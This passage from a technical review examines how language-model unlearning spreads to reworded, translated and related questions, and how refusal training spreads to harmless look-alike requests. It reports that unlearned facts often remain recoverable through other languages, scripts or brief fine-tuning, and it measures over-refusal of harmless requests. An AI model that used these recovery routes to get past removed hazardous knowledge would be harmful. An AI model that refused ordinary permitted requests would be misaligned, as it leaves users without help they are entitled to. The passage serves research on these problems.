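Here $v_f$ is the layer's original output for the name, and $h_f$ and $h_t$ are the hidden states for the old and new concepts. Another constraint keeps the outputs almost unchanged for activations collected from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. The edit took 21 seconds, whereas DPO took up to 40 minutes.

After concept redirection, Llama named *The Art of the Deal* as King's first novel. In Llama, the method reduced the target answers more than the other four methods did in every question form. In Mistral, it did so only for plain questions and multiple choice. NPO reduced the fill-in-the-blank answers more, and gradient ascent, NPO and DPO all reduced the spelled-out answers more, but they also did far more damage to the same kinds of answers about people the model was meant to remember. With concept redirection, no score on those people fell by more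 than 8 per cent in either model. But the method didn't remove the bias it was designed to fix, since the target answers in Llama still fell by 71 per cent on plain questions and 24 per cent on multiple choice. The edit also depends on the name, so a question that described King only as the author of *Carrie* might not trigger it. And since the model now gives confident false answers about King, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the true one is gone.

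### Rephrasings, aliases and indirect questions

The benchmark UGBench tests a wider range of questions. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, compared 13 unlearning methods on TOFU, questions about the Harry Potter books, and a set of short factual questions called ZsRE. If the unlearned question is "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", the benchmark also includes:

- a rephrasing, such as "Which person is Prince Charles's son?"
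- an alias, with "Charles Philip Arthur George" in place of "Prince Charles"
- the reversed relation, "Who is the father of Prince William?"
- a one-hop question, which needs the fact as a step: "When is Prince Charles' son's birthday?"

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods fail to generalise to rephrased questions, but judging by their results, the problem may be simpler. The table gives the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer, in per cent, after unlearning 5 per cent of TOFU from Llama 2 7B. PerMU is their own method.

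| | Original question | Rephrased question |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to use the knowledge, no training | 90 | 64 |
| Gradient ascent | 83 | 60 |
| NPO | 84 | 61 |
| PerMU | 39 | 32 |
| Model trained without the facts | 15 | 12 |

In every row, the models gave the answer less often to the rephrased questions than to the originals. The answer remained likely under both wordings after gradient ascent and NPO, because Wang and colleagues had tuned the learning rates to preserve the models' other abilities, and at those rates the methods unlearned very little. The tables don't include scores from before unlearning, but the scores of the untrained model with the instruction are a rough substitute. Compared with those, gradient ascent lowered the answer's probability by about 7 per cent on the original questions and 6 per cent on the rephrased ones, so the small amount of unlearning seems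 to have spread almost completely to the rephrasings.

Results for individual facts could still differ. After unlearning with one method, a model wrongly gave an invented author's genre as travelogues when asked the original question. It gave the correct answer, French literature, when the question was rephrased, so the fact was clearly still in the model.

Unlearning worked less well on less direct questions. In a test on ZsRE with a DeepSeek reasoning model, gradient ascent left the answer with a probability of 39 per cent on the original questions, 40 on rephrasings and 59 on one-hop questions. With NPO the figures were 35, 40 and 55. One-hop questions usually have a different answer, here a date instead of a name, so training never penalised the tokens in that answer. Answering them correctly doesn't prove that the model still combines the two facts, because it may have memorised the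 final answer separately. When questions used aliases, every existing training method left the correct answer at about 80 per cent or more in the small model Phi-1.3B, compared with 17 per cent in a model that had never seen the facts.

Wang and colleagues suggest that facts survive because paraphrased answers remain likely, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues described earlier, and because the correct answer's first token still rises to a high rank in the model's middle layers after gradient ascent. The second finding is evidence that gradient ascent hides facts rather than removing them, but this may not be true of every method. *Compared to What?* found that after NPO, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal states could recover the facts no better than it could from models that had never learned them.

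PerMU tries to block recall of the fact itself. It adds random noise to the input vectors of the words to which the model is most sensitive, usually the subject's name, and records the model's next-token predictions. Without a readable name, these predictions follow grammar and context instead of the fact. PerMU then subtracts a tenth of the ordinary predictions and trains the model towards the result:

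$$p_{\text{target}} = p(\cdot \mid x_{\text{noisy}}) - 0.1\, p(\cdot \mid x).$$

The subtraction lowers the probability of the correct answer and of everything else the fact had made likely, including synonyms, and the noisy predictions supply replacements. On rephrased questions, where a lower score is better, PerMU scored 32 per cent and the best earlier method 53, a relative improvement of 41 per cent. The improvement on the original questions was larger, at 50 per cent, so PerMU seems to unlearn more strongly overall rather than spread unusually well to other wordings. Its advantage nearly disappeared when the forget set grew to 10 per cent of the data, at 40.9 against 41.2 for the best competitor. It also lowered the probability of correct answers on retained facts to 85 per cent, while most other methods kept it above 94. On one-hop questions with the reasoning model, PerMU left the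 answer at 55 per cent, no better than NPO.

### Asking in another language

A translation changes nearly every token in the question, and often every token in the answer. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, measured what survives across 174 combinations of language and script. They taught small Qwen, Llama and Aya models TOFU's invented facts in one of 27 languages, unlearned some of the facts in the same language, and then asked about them in the others. For each model they also trained a copy that never saw the facts. Residual access is the share of the learned advantage that remains:

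$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{never taught}}}{p_{\text{taught}} - p_{\text{never taught}}}$$

Each $p$ is the average length-adjusted probability of the correct answer. $R$ is 1 if unlearning had no effect and 0 if the model scores the same as one that never learned the facts. Skow and colleagues stopped each run once unlearning had removed at least 95 per cent of the advantage in the training language, so that no method could look better merely because it ran longer.

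The table shows the percentage of access that each of three methods removed, $100(1-R)$, and the access left in the worst language. SimNPO is a version of NPO without a frozen reference model, GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on retained facts, and RMU disturbs the model's internal representation of the forget set.

| Method | Training language | Question translated | Question and answer translated | Left in the worst language |
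|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97 | 91 | 82 | 49 |
| GradDiff | 100 | 96 | 111 | 26 |
| RMU | 100 | 91 | 64 | 75 |

When only the question was in another language, the answer's tokens stayed the same and unlearning carried over almost fully. When the answer was in another language too, SimNPO and RMU removed less, and RMU removed at least 90 per cent of access to the fact in only 18 per cent of languages. But there was also less to remove, because learning a fact in one language had raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in that language but by only 0.09, on average, when both question and answer were in another.

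GradDiff's 111 per cent means that the model gave correct answers less probability than a model that had never learned them did. That unusually low probability is itself a trace of the learned answers, so it doesn't show more complete forgetting. *Compared to What?* found this over-suppression in every unlearned model it tested, and no other sign identified all of them.

Unlearning spread much less when the model had learned the same facts in several languages. Skow and colleagues trained nine models on the facts in six languages each, then ran SimNPO in just one. On average, 72 to 88 per cent of access remained in the other five. English was the best single choice in eight of the nine models, but it still left at least 64 per cent of access. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) trained a model on TOFU in ten languages and also found that unlearning mostly stayed in the language where it was applied.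 Differences in syntax were the best predictor of how far it spread, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, which explains at most 16 per cent of the variation. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer also depends on how closely the languages are related, their scripts and how much of each was in the model's original training data. In that study, unlearning mainly changed the later layers, and the knowledge could return in several languages at once, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

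### Scripts and sentence patterns

Unlearning a fact for one wording of a question may not spread to another wording, even when the answer is identical. Skow and colleagues trained a model to unlearn facts using Hindi questions in Roman letters, with the answers in the usual Hindi script. For one question about an author's genre, the score of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

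The higher starting score explains part of this, because the log-odds of a nearly certain answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of everything else) can fall a long way before its probability visibly drops. But if each score is treated as the probability of a single token, the log-odds fell by more than 7 with the Roman question and by only about 1 with the Hindi one, so the penalty must have had a much weaker effect in the second script. Sixteen runs with two methods confirmed that suppression was far stronger when the test used the same script as training. The penalised tokens were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from how the model represented the question.

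English paraphrases differed less. Skow and colleagues sorted them by grammatical type and compared, question by question, which type gave the correct answer the highest probability after SimNPO. Paraphrases that changed a modal verb, such as "can" or "would", ranked highest in 68 per cent of their comparisons. The figure was 59 per cent for those that moved information between main and subordinate clauses, and 58 per cent for those that switched between questions, statements and commands. For example, the right name scored 0.83 after a request beginning "Tell me the full name of the author" and 0.62 after a reordered "What is" question about the same author.

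A high rank doesn't necessarily mean that a paraphrase resists unlearning. Modal-verb paraphrases had won 78 per cent of comparisons before unlearning, so their lead shrank. The other two types rose by about four points each, so they are more likely to be wordings that a penalty reaches less easily. These win rates only rank the types against each other, and don't show how much of the fact remained under each type.

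### Choosing which languages to train on

One remedy is to unlearn the fact in every language. In the six-language models, after unlearning in English alone, 55 per cent of generated answers across all six languages still fully disclosed the fact. Unlearning in all six reduced this to 14 per cent, but raised the share of unreadable answers from 3 to 17 per cent. The best set of three languages came close to this result, with 20 per cent of answers fully disclosing the fact and 13 per cent unreadable.

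Skow and colleagues' method, COVER, tries to pick a good set of three languages in advance. Using harmless example questions in each language, it checks whether the model's hidden embedding of a question is closer to that of its translation than to those of other questions. A set of languages scores well if every language left out has a close match in the set. A simple formula, fitted to the results of earlier unlearning runs, combines several such measures.

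On new sets of facts, COVER lowered the average residual access in the languages left out by 8 to 27 per cent, compared with choosing three languages at random. Random choices left 37 to 50 per cent of access, and COVER left 27 to 45 per cent. The smallest reduction, in a Llama model, varied so much with the order of the training data that it may not be real. On news articles with human translations, the improvement was at most 6 per cent. Picking the three languages that had worked best individually was not a reliable alternative. In Llama, it led to full disclosure in 32 per cent of answers, compared with 26 per cent for COVER. Two languages that each work well may affect the same other languages and leave the rest unchanged.

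### How the model first learned the fact

The multilingual results suggest that how a penalty spreads depends on how the model learned the fact. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) tested this within English in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*. They taught models invented biographies, using either one sentence or three paraphrases for each fact, and then made the models unlearn some of the facts. They tested the models with wordings used in neither stage. To compare runs, they plotted the loss of the targeted facts against the loss of the facts meant to be kept, and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that both were lost at the same rate.

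Learning from paraphrases gave equal or better results in 44 of 48 comparisons, although the area grew by only about 0.03 on average. One likely reason is that paraphrases teach the model what the wordings have in common. Llama 2 7B gave the correct answer a probability of 0.68 in unseen wordings after training on paraphrases, and 0.47 after training on single sentences. If different wordings produce the same internal representation, a penalty on one should affect the others more.

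Facts were harder to unlearn when the model had learned them as part of a longer biography. When the facts to remove and the facts to keep appeared in the same passages, most areas were close to 0.5, so unlearning removed both at similar rates. Wu and colleagues improved the results by unlearning everything about a person at once, or by writing the original passages as separate sentences with one fact each.

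Facts that appear more often in training are harder to remove. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as the rest. They unlearned questions and answers about these people, then asked the models to complete the biographies, which had not been used in unlearning. After gradient ascent, accuracy on the questions fell below 20 per cent for both frequent and infrequent people. But in the example they describe most fully, the model kept about 20 percentage points more of its biography accuracy for frequent people than for infrequent ones. Larger models kept more of the biographies than smaller ones. When the training instead taught the reply "I don't know", biography accuracy never fell below 98 per cent for the model in that example, so those facts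 had only become harder to elicit.

The effect of frequency may depend on how probable an answer was before the penalty. If a penalty lowers the log-odds of two answers by 4, an answer with a probability of 0.9 drops to 0.14, but one with a probability of 0.999 drops only to 0.95. Repetition could easily produce this difference in starting probabilities, and a test of accuracy would have missed it because it would have scored both answers as correct.

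These two studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues measured how selective unlearning was by comparing targeted facts with retained facts that the model had learned in the same way. Krishnan and colleagues measured how much of a fact survived. Their results seem to conflict because the frequent biographies also came in more varied wordings, but both could hold. Varied wording could make a penalty more selective while repetition makes the fact harder to remove.

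Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern with real facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared close together in that data. After unlearning, the model could still answer paraphrased questions about frequent facts more often than about rare ones. When it did stop giving the frequent answers, its score on a true-or-false test of the same facts stayed at 99 per cent or higher. Frequent real facts probably differ from rare ones in other ways too, but the GPT-2 experiment controlled for that.

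Most of the other experiments on rewording and translation used invented facts that models had learned in a short round of extra training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, found that unlearning removes such facts much faster than facts from the original training. Results on TOFU therefore probably overstate how thoroughly a penalty would remove something that appeared thousands of times in the original training data.

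## How far does unlearning reach into related knowledge?

Unlearning one set of facts also damages facts that nobody meant to remove. The damage usually shrinks with distance from the target but rarely disappears, and facts about different subjects can be close together in the model.

The first-order rule from the second section suggests that distance from the forgotten facts should matter, because facts whose gradients overlap more should change together more. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) finds this pattern in a simple linear model, where retained examples closer to the forget set change more. It also shows that further training on retained data doesn't remove the pattern. In a real language model, the features also change during training.

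### Questions at a measured distance

Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured the damage at many distances from the target. They started from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on weapons-relevant biology that researchers often use as a target for unlearning. A language model named the main topic of each question, such as *Bacillus anthracis*, which gave 584 different topics. For each topic, a search system used text embeddings to list the 1,000 nearest articles in the English Wikipedia. An article's rank in the list is its distance from the topic. The language model then extracted facts from each article and used them to write five questions. The benchmark has 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics.

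In the ranking of articles for the influenza B virus, influenza A is in the top ten and avian influenza is between 10th and 50th. Herd immunity and DNA sequencing are between 250th and 500th. The articles ranked below 500th are unrelated to flu, and one is about a database program.

These distances are rough, so only broad bands of distance are meaningful, not small differences in rank. Wikipedia has so many articles on influenza that the 400th result may still be relevant, while the 50th may be off topic for a subject with few articles. A search for the herbicide Agent Orange also returns an album of that name. When Rinberg and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two articles was closer to a topic, the workers agreed with the ranking 85 to 97 per cent of the time if one article was in the top ten and the other was distant. If both were distant, they agreed with it no more often than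 chance.

### Eight methods, eight curves

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had put through different unlearning methods. Of these methods, GradDiff relies most directly on penalizing outputs. Five others mainly disturb hidden embeddings. RMU pushes the embeddings in a random direction, RMU+LAT adds adversarial training, RepNoise makes them resemble noise, representation rerouting (RR) turns them away from their original direction, and PB&J removes the directions linked to the target. ELM trains the model to imitate a model that lacks the target knowledge, and TAR trains it to resist later attempts to restore that knowledge.

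The original model's accuracy was high at every distance. All eight methods reduced it on the nearest topics. The loss shrank with distance, but some remained beyond place 50. The table describes the curves that differed most.

| Method | Accuracy on the nearest topics | Accuracy on distant topics |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | More than 25% below the original | Still clearly reduced |
| TAR | More than 25% below the original | Still clearly reduced |
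| ELM | Reduced | Recovers smoothly with distance |
| RR | Moderately reduced | Close to the original |
| PB&J | Moderately reduced | Close to the original |

The methods that reduced accuracy most near the target also tended to reduce it most far away. Because the comparison doesn't control for how much each method made the model forget, it doesn't show that penalties on outputs spread further than changes to hidden embeddings. The effect also depended on the stage of training. Across eight checkpoints, accuracy kept falling under RMU, while under ELM and GradDiff it fell and then partly recovered.

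The curves depended less on the base model. ELM produced nearly identical losses at each distance in Llama, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and Rinberg and colleagues infer that the curve is a property of the method. Their evidence comes mainly from one method, and the four models aren't fully independent because Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral.

In every combination of model and method that *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) tested, unlearning damaged the penalised passages most, then other passages from the same subject area, then passages from other areas. The study sorted Wikipedia passages into ten areas, ran unlearning on 100 sets of 50 passages, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives a text less probability. Gradient ascent multiplied the perplexity of the penalised passages by 5.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and by 12.9 in Qwen2.5-7B. With NPO and with a method that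 lowers the target tokens' logits, the factor was between 1.05 and 1.65.

In Llama, gradient ascent multiplied perplexity by 3.8 on passages in the same subject area as the penalised ones and by 2.4 on passages about other subjects. The logarithm of each factor is the average fall in log-probability per token. This fall was about 81 per cent as large in the same area as on the penalised passages, and about 54 per cent as large on other subjects. Much of the damage to this model was therefore general. The lack of a loss term for retained text probably made this worse.

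### The exact questions suffer most

The models in RippleBench did far worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the nearest topics. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly suppressed answers to particular questions and left the underlying concepts in place. This would fit the weak transfer between question forms described in the previous section.

But the size of the gap is uncertain because the two sets of questions differ. In the generated questions, the right answer is B or C 82 per cent of the time. A damaged model that always chose C would score 44 per cent on them, compared with 25 per cent on a balanced test, so it would seem to have kept some knowledge of the neighbouring topics. Crowd workers found the generated questions about equally answerable at all distances, but that check didn't include the WMDP questions. The gap is also smaller when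 the graph plots distance as embedding similarity instead of rank.

Su and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they made all their quiz questions from Wikipedia passages in the same way. After gradient ascent, Llama's accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the penalised passages (from 61.4 to 52.1 per cent), by 3.6 points on other passages in the same area (from 57.9 to 54.3), and by 2.8 points on the remaining areas (from 59.0 to 56.2). The damage was therefore much smaller outside the penalised passages, and whether the other passages were in the same area made little difference. This test covered only one model and one method.

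Unlearning can severely damage knowledge in some areas even when the average loss is small. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated test questions around the unlearned content and in other areas where the model might fail. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7 per cent of questions that the original model could answer, although standard benchmarks showed little damage. Because the questions targeted likely failures, this figure doesn't measure how common the damage is.

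Unlearning also does more damage to retained facts that are closer to the forgotten ones in the model's own representations. In *GONE* (2026), the retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones ended up with answer probabilities about 10 per cent lower than those of the least similar. To limit this damage, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, train more often on the retained examples nearest to the forget set, since these are the most likely to be damaged.

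### Forgetting other people's data

Personal data can be used to test whether unlearning spreads between facts that have little logical connection, such as two people's email addresses. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on personal details from the emails of the energy company Enron. They then applied unlearning to the details of 20 per cent of the people and asked the model for everyone's details. They also tried to recover the data by briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model on 50 samples.

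The table gives the percentage of personal details that the model revealed. The last column gives the score for its answers to questions about the news articles, which it was supposed to remember.

| Model | Asked directly: targeted people | Asked directly: others | After fine-tuning: targeted people | After fine-tuning: others | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5 | 14.5 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 27.4 |
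| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 54.3 | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 56.8 | 58.2 | 23.8 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 20.3 | 8.4 |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 26.7 |

(For the first and last models, each figure covers everyone together.)

The penalties spread almost completely to people whose data had not been penalised. Even when Chen and colleagues targeted only 5 per cent of the people, the model revealed less than 1 per cent of the details of either the targeted or the untargeted people when asked directly. But fine-tuning recovered most of the data, equally for both groups, so gradient ascent and NPO had mainly stopped the model from giving the answers. RMU, which disturbs hidden embeddings, made recovery much harder but also ruined the model's answers about the news.

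The spread didn't follow social ties. Chen and colleagues mapped a network of who had emailed whom and scored each person's closeness to the targeted people. The correlation between closeness and the fall in the log-probability of a person's data was −0.05. One of the best-connected addresses even became about 42 times more likely. The spread didn't require links between people either. In a test on the birthplaces and birth dates of invented authors from TOFU, gradient ascent reduced direct answers from 42 per cent to zero for both targeted and untargeted authors.

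Gradients predicted the spread of forgetting much better than hidden embeddings did. For each untargeted person, Chen and colleagues computed the inner product between the gradient for that person's data and the average gradient for the targeted data. This inner product had a correlation with forgetting of 0.73 under gradient ascent and 0.55 under NPO, while the correlation for embedding similarity was at most 0.36. The first-order rule uses the same inner product, so the result shows the rule can remain useful over a whole training run. Part of the correlation may come from the size of the gradients, because the model's outputs on data with large gradients change easily under many different updates.

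The spread could also reduce how much data has to be unlearned. Unlearning only the tenth of the data whose gradients best matched the average left 32 per cent recoverable by fine-tuning, about the same as unlearning a random half.

The wording of the questions may explain much of this. Every question had the form "Tell me the [type of data] of [person]", and the retained data consisted of news articles, so nothing in training rewarded the model for continuing to answer such questions about anyone. The model could satisfy the penalties by learning not to answer this kind of question at all. An experiment that kept some people's details in the retain set would show whether a penalty can suppress one person's details without suppressing another's.

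### Why facts with the same form fall together

Sondej and Yang (2025) explain in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that a model can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by losing the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of putting an answer after "is". They compared the update for this sentence with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" and found a cosine similarity of 0.84. They describe the Madrid fact as being unlearned 84 per cent as strongly as the Paris fact. This figure is a prediction from the updates rather than a measured loss of probability, and it is accurate to first order only if the two gradients are equally long.

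This happens because of how gradients combine within a layer. When each gradient comes from a single token, the inner product of two gradients for one weight matrix equals the inner product of the layer's inputs multiplied by the inner product of the error signals backpropagated from the output. The same factorization applied to the output matrix in the comparison of right and wrong solutions.

Sondej and Yang found that, at the position just before the answer, the inputs were very similar across different facts and the error signals were somewhat less similar. Much of each vector represented general features of the sentence, and only a small part was specific to France or Spain.

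This suggests removing the shared part before making the update. Sondej and Yang used "The capital of Italy is Rome" as a guide to what the facts had in common. They first blocked changes to the individual weights that seemed responsible for the damage. The unwanted effect on Madrid was then 33 per cent as large as the wanted effect on the paraphrase "France's capital is Paris". Blocking whole rows and columns of the matrix cut this to 5 per cent. At least in this example, a penalty can therefore reach a rewording of a fact with much less harm to a neighbouring fact. Their full method removes the most common directions in both vectors. On hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, it disrupted general performance about 30 times less than the best earlier method.

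### Tigers, lions and shared layers

Image classification makes it easier to test whether damage spreads through shared layers. In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) trained a small network to recognise 26 kinds of object in photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings. For each image, the network gives every label a score called an energy and outputs the label with the lowest energy. To make it unlearn tigers, they raised the energy of the label "tiger" for sketches of tigers.

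The network then also failed on 84 per cent of tigers in the other three styles, and its accuracy on lions fell by 75 per cent. Unlearning scissors reduced accuracy on pliers by 46 per cent. But the training included an extra term that deliberately spread some of the forgetting to similar images, so these figures overstate how far unlearning would spread without that term.

Similarity also did not explain the size of the loss. Unlearning lions reduced accuracy on tigers by only 9 per cent, although the similarity score was almost the same in both directions. The first-order rule is symmetric too, so something else must cause the difference, such as the competing labels or the many steps of training.

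Ahmed and colleagues then varied how much of the network they trained. Its backbone, which turns an image into features, has several stages. The table shows the correlation between a retained class's similarity to tigers and its loss of accuracy.

| Part trained | Tiger sketches misclassified | Accuracy on retained images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layers only, backbone frozen | 60.6% | 92.1% | 0.52 |
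| Small adapters in the last stage | 66.6% | 89.3% | 0.54 |
| Small adapters in the last two stages | 62.7% | 87.0% | 0.64 |
| Whole last stage | 96.1% | 77.9% | 0.76 |
| Whole last stage, without the extra term | 73.6% | 82.8% | 0.63 |

The rise from 0.52 to 0.76 suggests that damage follows similarity more closely when training can change the shared features. But the network forgot many more tigers in the second case, so stronger unlearning could explain part of the increase. The two runs with adapters are a better comparison. Training a second stage raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.64 even though the network forgot slightly fewer tigers. All of these correlations depend heavily on lions, the nearest class. When Ahmed and colleagues compared only the ranks of the classes, the correlation was 0.22 with the backbone frozen and 0.44 with the whole last stage trained.

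The last row shows that forgetting still spread without the extra term, but this wasn't inevitable. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, completely unlearning one class without the term left the other nine with 98.5 per cent of their accuracy on average.

The general mechanism should carry over to language models, because they also use the same parameters for many facts, but the numbers may not. This classifier chooses among 26 fixed labels, and its classes are neighbours if they look alike. A language model's facts can share a sentence pattern, a type of answer or individual tokens, and the results on capitals and email addresses suggest that these similarities can matter more than a shared subject.

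### Which layers to train in a language model

Several studies of language models find that changing early layers reduces general usefulness the most. In *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), training four early layers lowered a general usefulness score from 2.90 to 2.05 and removed little of the target knowledge. Training four middle and late layers removed much more of it and left the score at 2.91. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also finds that acting on earlier layers reduces usefulness, and suggests that these layers hold basic concepts that the forget and retain sets share.

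*KUDA* (2026), however, found that the deepest layers weren't the best choice for unlearning, and Sondej and Yang got their best results from layers 6 to 12 of a 32-layer Llama model. The best layers probably depend on the method as well as the model. These comparisons measured general ability, so they don't show whether the choice of layers protects the facts closest to the target.

Chen and colleagues measured how unlearning some people's personal details affected other people's. They pulled the hidden embeddings of the targeted details back towards those of the model before it was trained on the emails, starting from different layers of a 28-layer model. When they started at layer 20, fine-tuning could recover 34 per cent of the targeted people's details and 30 per cent of other people's. The figures were 48 and 48 per cent from layer 16, and 49 and 48 per cent from layer 24. The choice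 of layer changed how much the model forgot but didn't make the forgetting more selective.

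## Does refusal training carry over to reworded requests and to harmless look-alikes?

Refusal training carries over unevenly to both. Models refuse many harmful requests that were never in their training data, though less reliably when the wording or language changes. They also refuse some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

A typical training set pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the loss as

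$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful } x} -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless } x} -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{answer}} \mid x),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on refusals. Refusals displace harmful answers without any direct penalty on them, and a refusal that also becomes more likely after a harmless request displaces the helpful answer too. (Preference training can teach refusals too, though it can weaken them when both answers in a pair are refusals, as Razin and colleagues found.)

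*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training set with about 5 per cent refusals is often enough to make a model respond safely to about 95 per cent of harmful prompts. Most of those prompts are new to the model, so refusal must spread beyond the training examples. It can spread too little, so that the model answers harmful requests, or too far, so that it refuses harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal.

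### Other wordings and other languages

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* that models did not always refuse natural requests related to ones they had refused.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) finds that safety training in English doesn't reliably transfer to other languages, and offers training data in 12 European languages to address this. Large models such as Llama-70B kept their safe behaviour well, while smaller ones did poorly, especially in languages with little training text.

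*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with less training text, even though their internal representations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. It used these representations to score requests in 23 languages for harmfulness, then measured the AUC, which is the chance that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above 0.5 for even the weakest. The internal signal of harm was smaller in the languages with less training text, which may be why it led to a refusal less often.

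The mechanism that produces refusals also seems to be partly shared between languages. Researchers can extract a "refusal direction" from a model's hidden embeddings and shift the embeddings along it to change how often the model refuses. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that directions from languages with at least partial safety training worked broadly in other languages, while directions from languages in which the model was strongly misaligned did not.

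### Testing harmless look-alikes

A model that refused everything would pass any test made only of harmful requests, so over-refusal benchmarks include harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 of these, written by hand, along with harmful prompts for contrast. A typical harmless prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process, which sounds violent but concerns a computer program. OR-Bench (2024) is larger, with 80,000 harmless look-alikes in ten categories. A language model generated these prompts, and other models checked them. OR-Bench also has a subset of about 1,300 prompts that strong models often refuse, and a separate set of harmful prompts so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

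Scores for recent models range from almost 0 to almost 90 per cent, mainly because the tests differ. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) used the hard part of OR-Bench. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests spoken requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested paraphrases of harmless prompts from OR-Bench and two other collections. RefusalBench is a public leaderboard, and *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* is a commentary that reports Anthropic's own test results.

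| Model | Test | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | OR-Bench, hard part | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | AOR-Bench | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | RefusalBench | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | RefusalBench | 4% |
| Grok 4.20 | RefusalBench | 3% |
| o3 | Paraphrases by Anonto and colleagues | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Paraphrases by Anonto and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's tests | 0.23% |

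The hard part of OR-Bench contains only prompts that models tend to refuse, so the first figure doesn't mean that Qwen3.5-4B refuses most harmless requests. Only scores from the same test are comparable, and even then, models that score similarly on harmless requests can treat other requests very differently. Gemini and Grok did so on RefusalBench, where Gemini refused 17 per cent of "dual-use" requests, which could serve good or bad ends, and Grok refused 82 per cent.

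Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports one of the lowest over-refusal rates among the company's recent models. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that this model also rarely over-refused, but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in a test by the company Vals AI. However, Anthropic had added safeguards that block certain tasks in these fields, which can raise the refusal rate without any learned refusals, so the result is weak evidence of how refusal training spreads.

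### Why refusing one request raises refusals of another

By the first-order rule, rewarding a refusal of a harmful request $x$ changes the log-probability of the same refusal after a harmless look-alike $x'$ in proportion to the inner product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Suppose that a refusal starts with a probability of 1 per cent after both requests, and that training raises its log-odds 70 per cent as much after the look-alike as after the harmful request. If the log-odds rise by 6 after the harmful request, the model refuses it 80 per cent of the time and the look-alike 40 per cent. If they rise by 10, it refuses the harmful request 99.5 per cent of the time and the look-alike 92 per cent. Training harder on the harmful request therefore makes the model refuse the look-alike much more often, unless other training examples counteract the effect.

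Lu and colleagues saw refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together in this way. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts and the smallest to 75 per cent, but all three refused more than 20 per cent of harmless look-alikes. For part of its training, the smallest model had about a 10 per cent chance of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

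To explain this, they used the kernel $K$ from Ren and Sutherland's formula, which determines how training on one prompt affects the logits for another. They considered only the first token of the response, on the grounds that it largely decides whether the rest is a refusal. They approximated the kernel for the model's most likely tokens and a subset of its parameters. They then measured the coupling between two prompts as

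$$\frac{\lVert K(x', x) \rVert_F}{\lVert K(x', x') \rVert_F},$$

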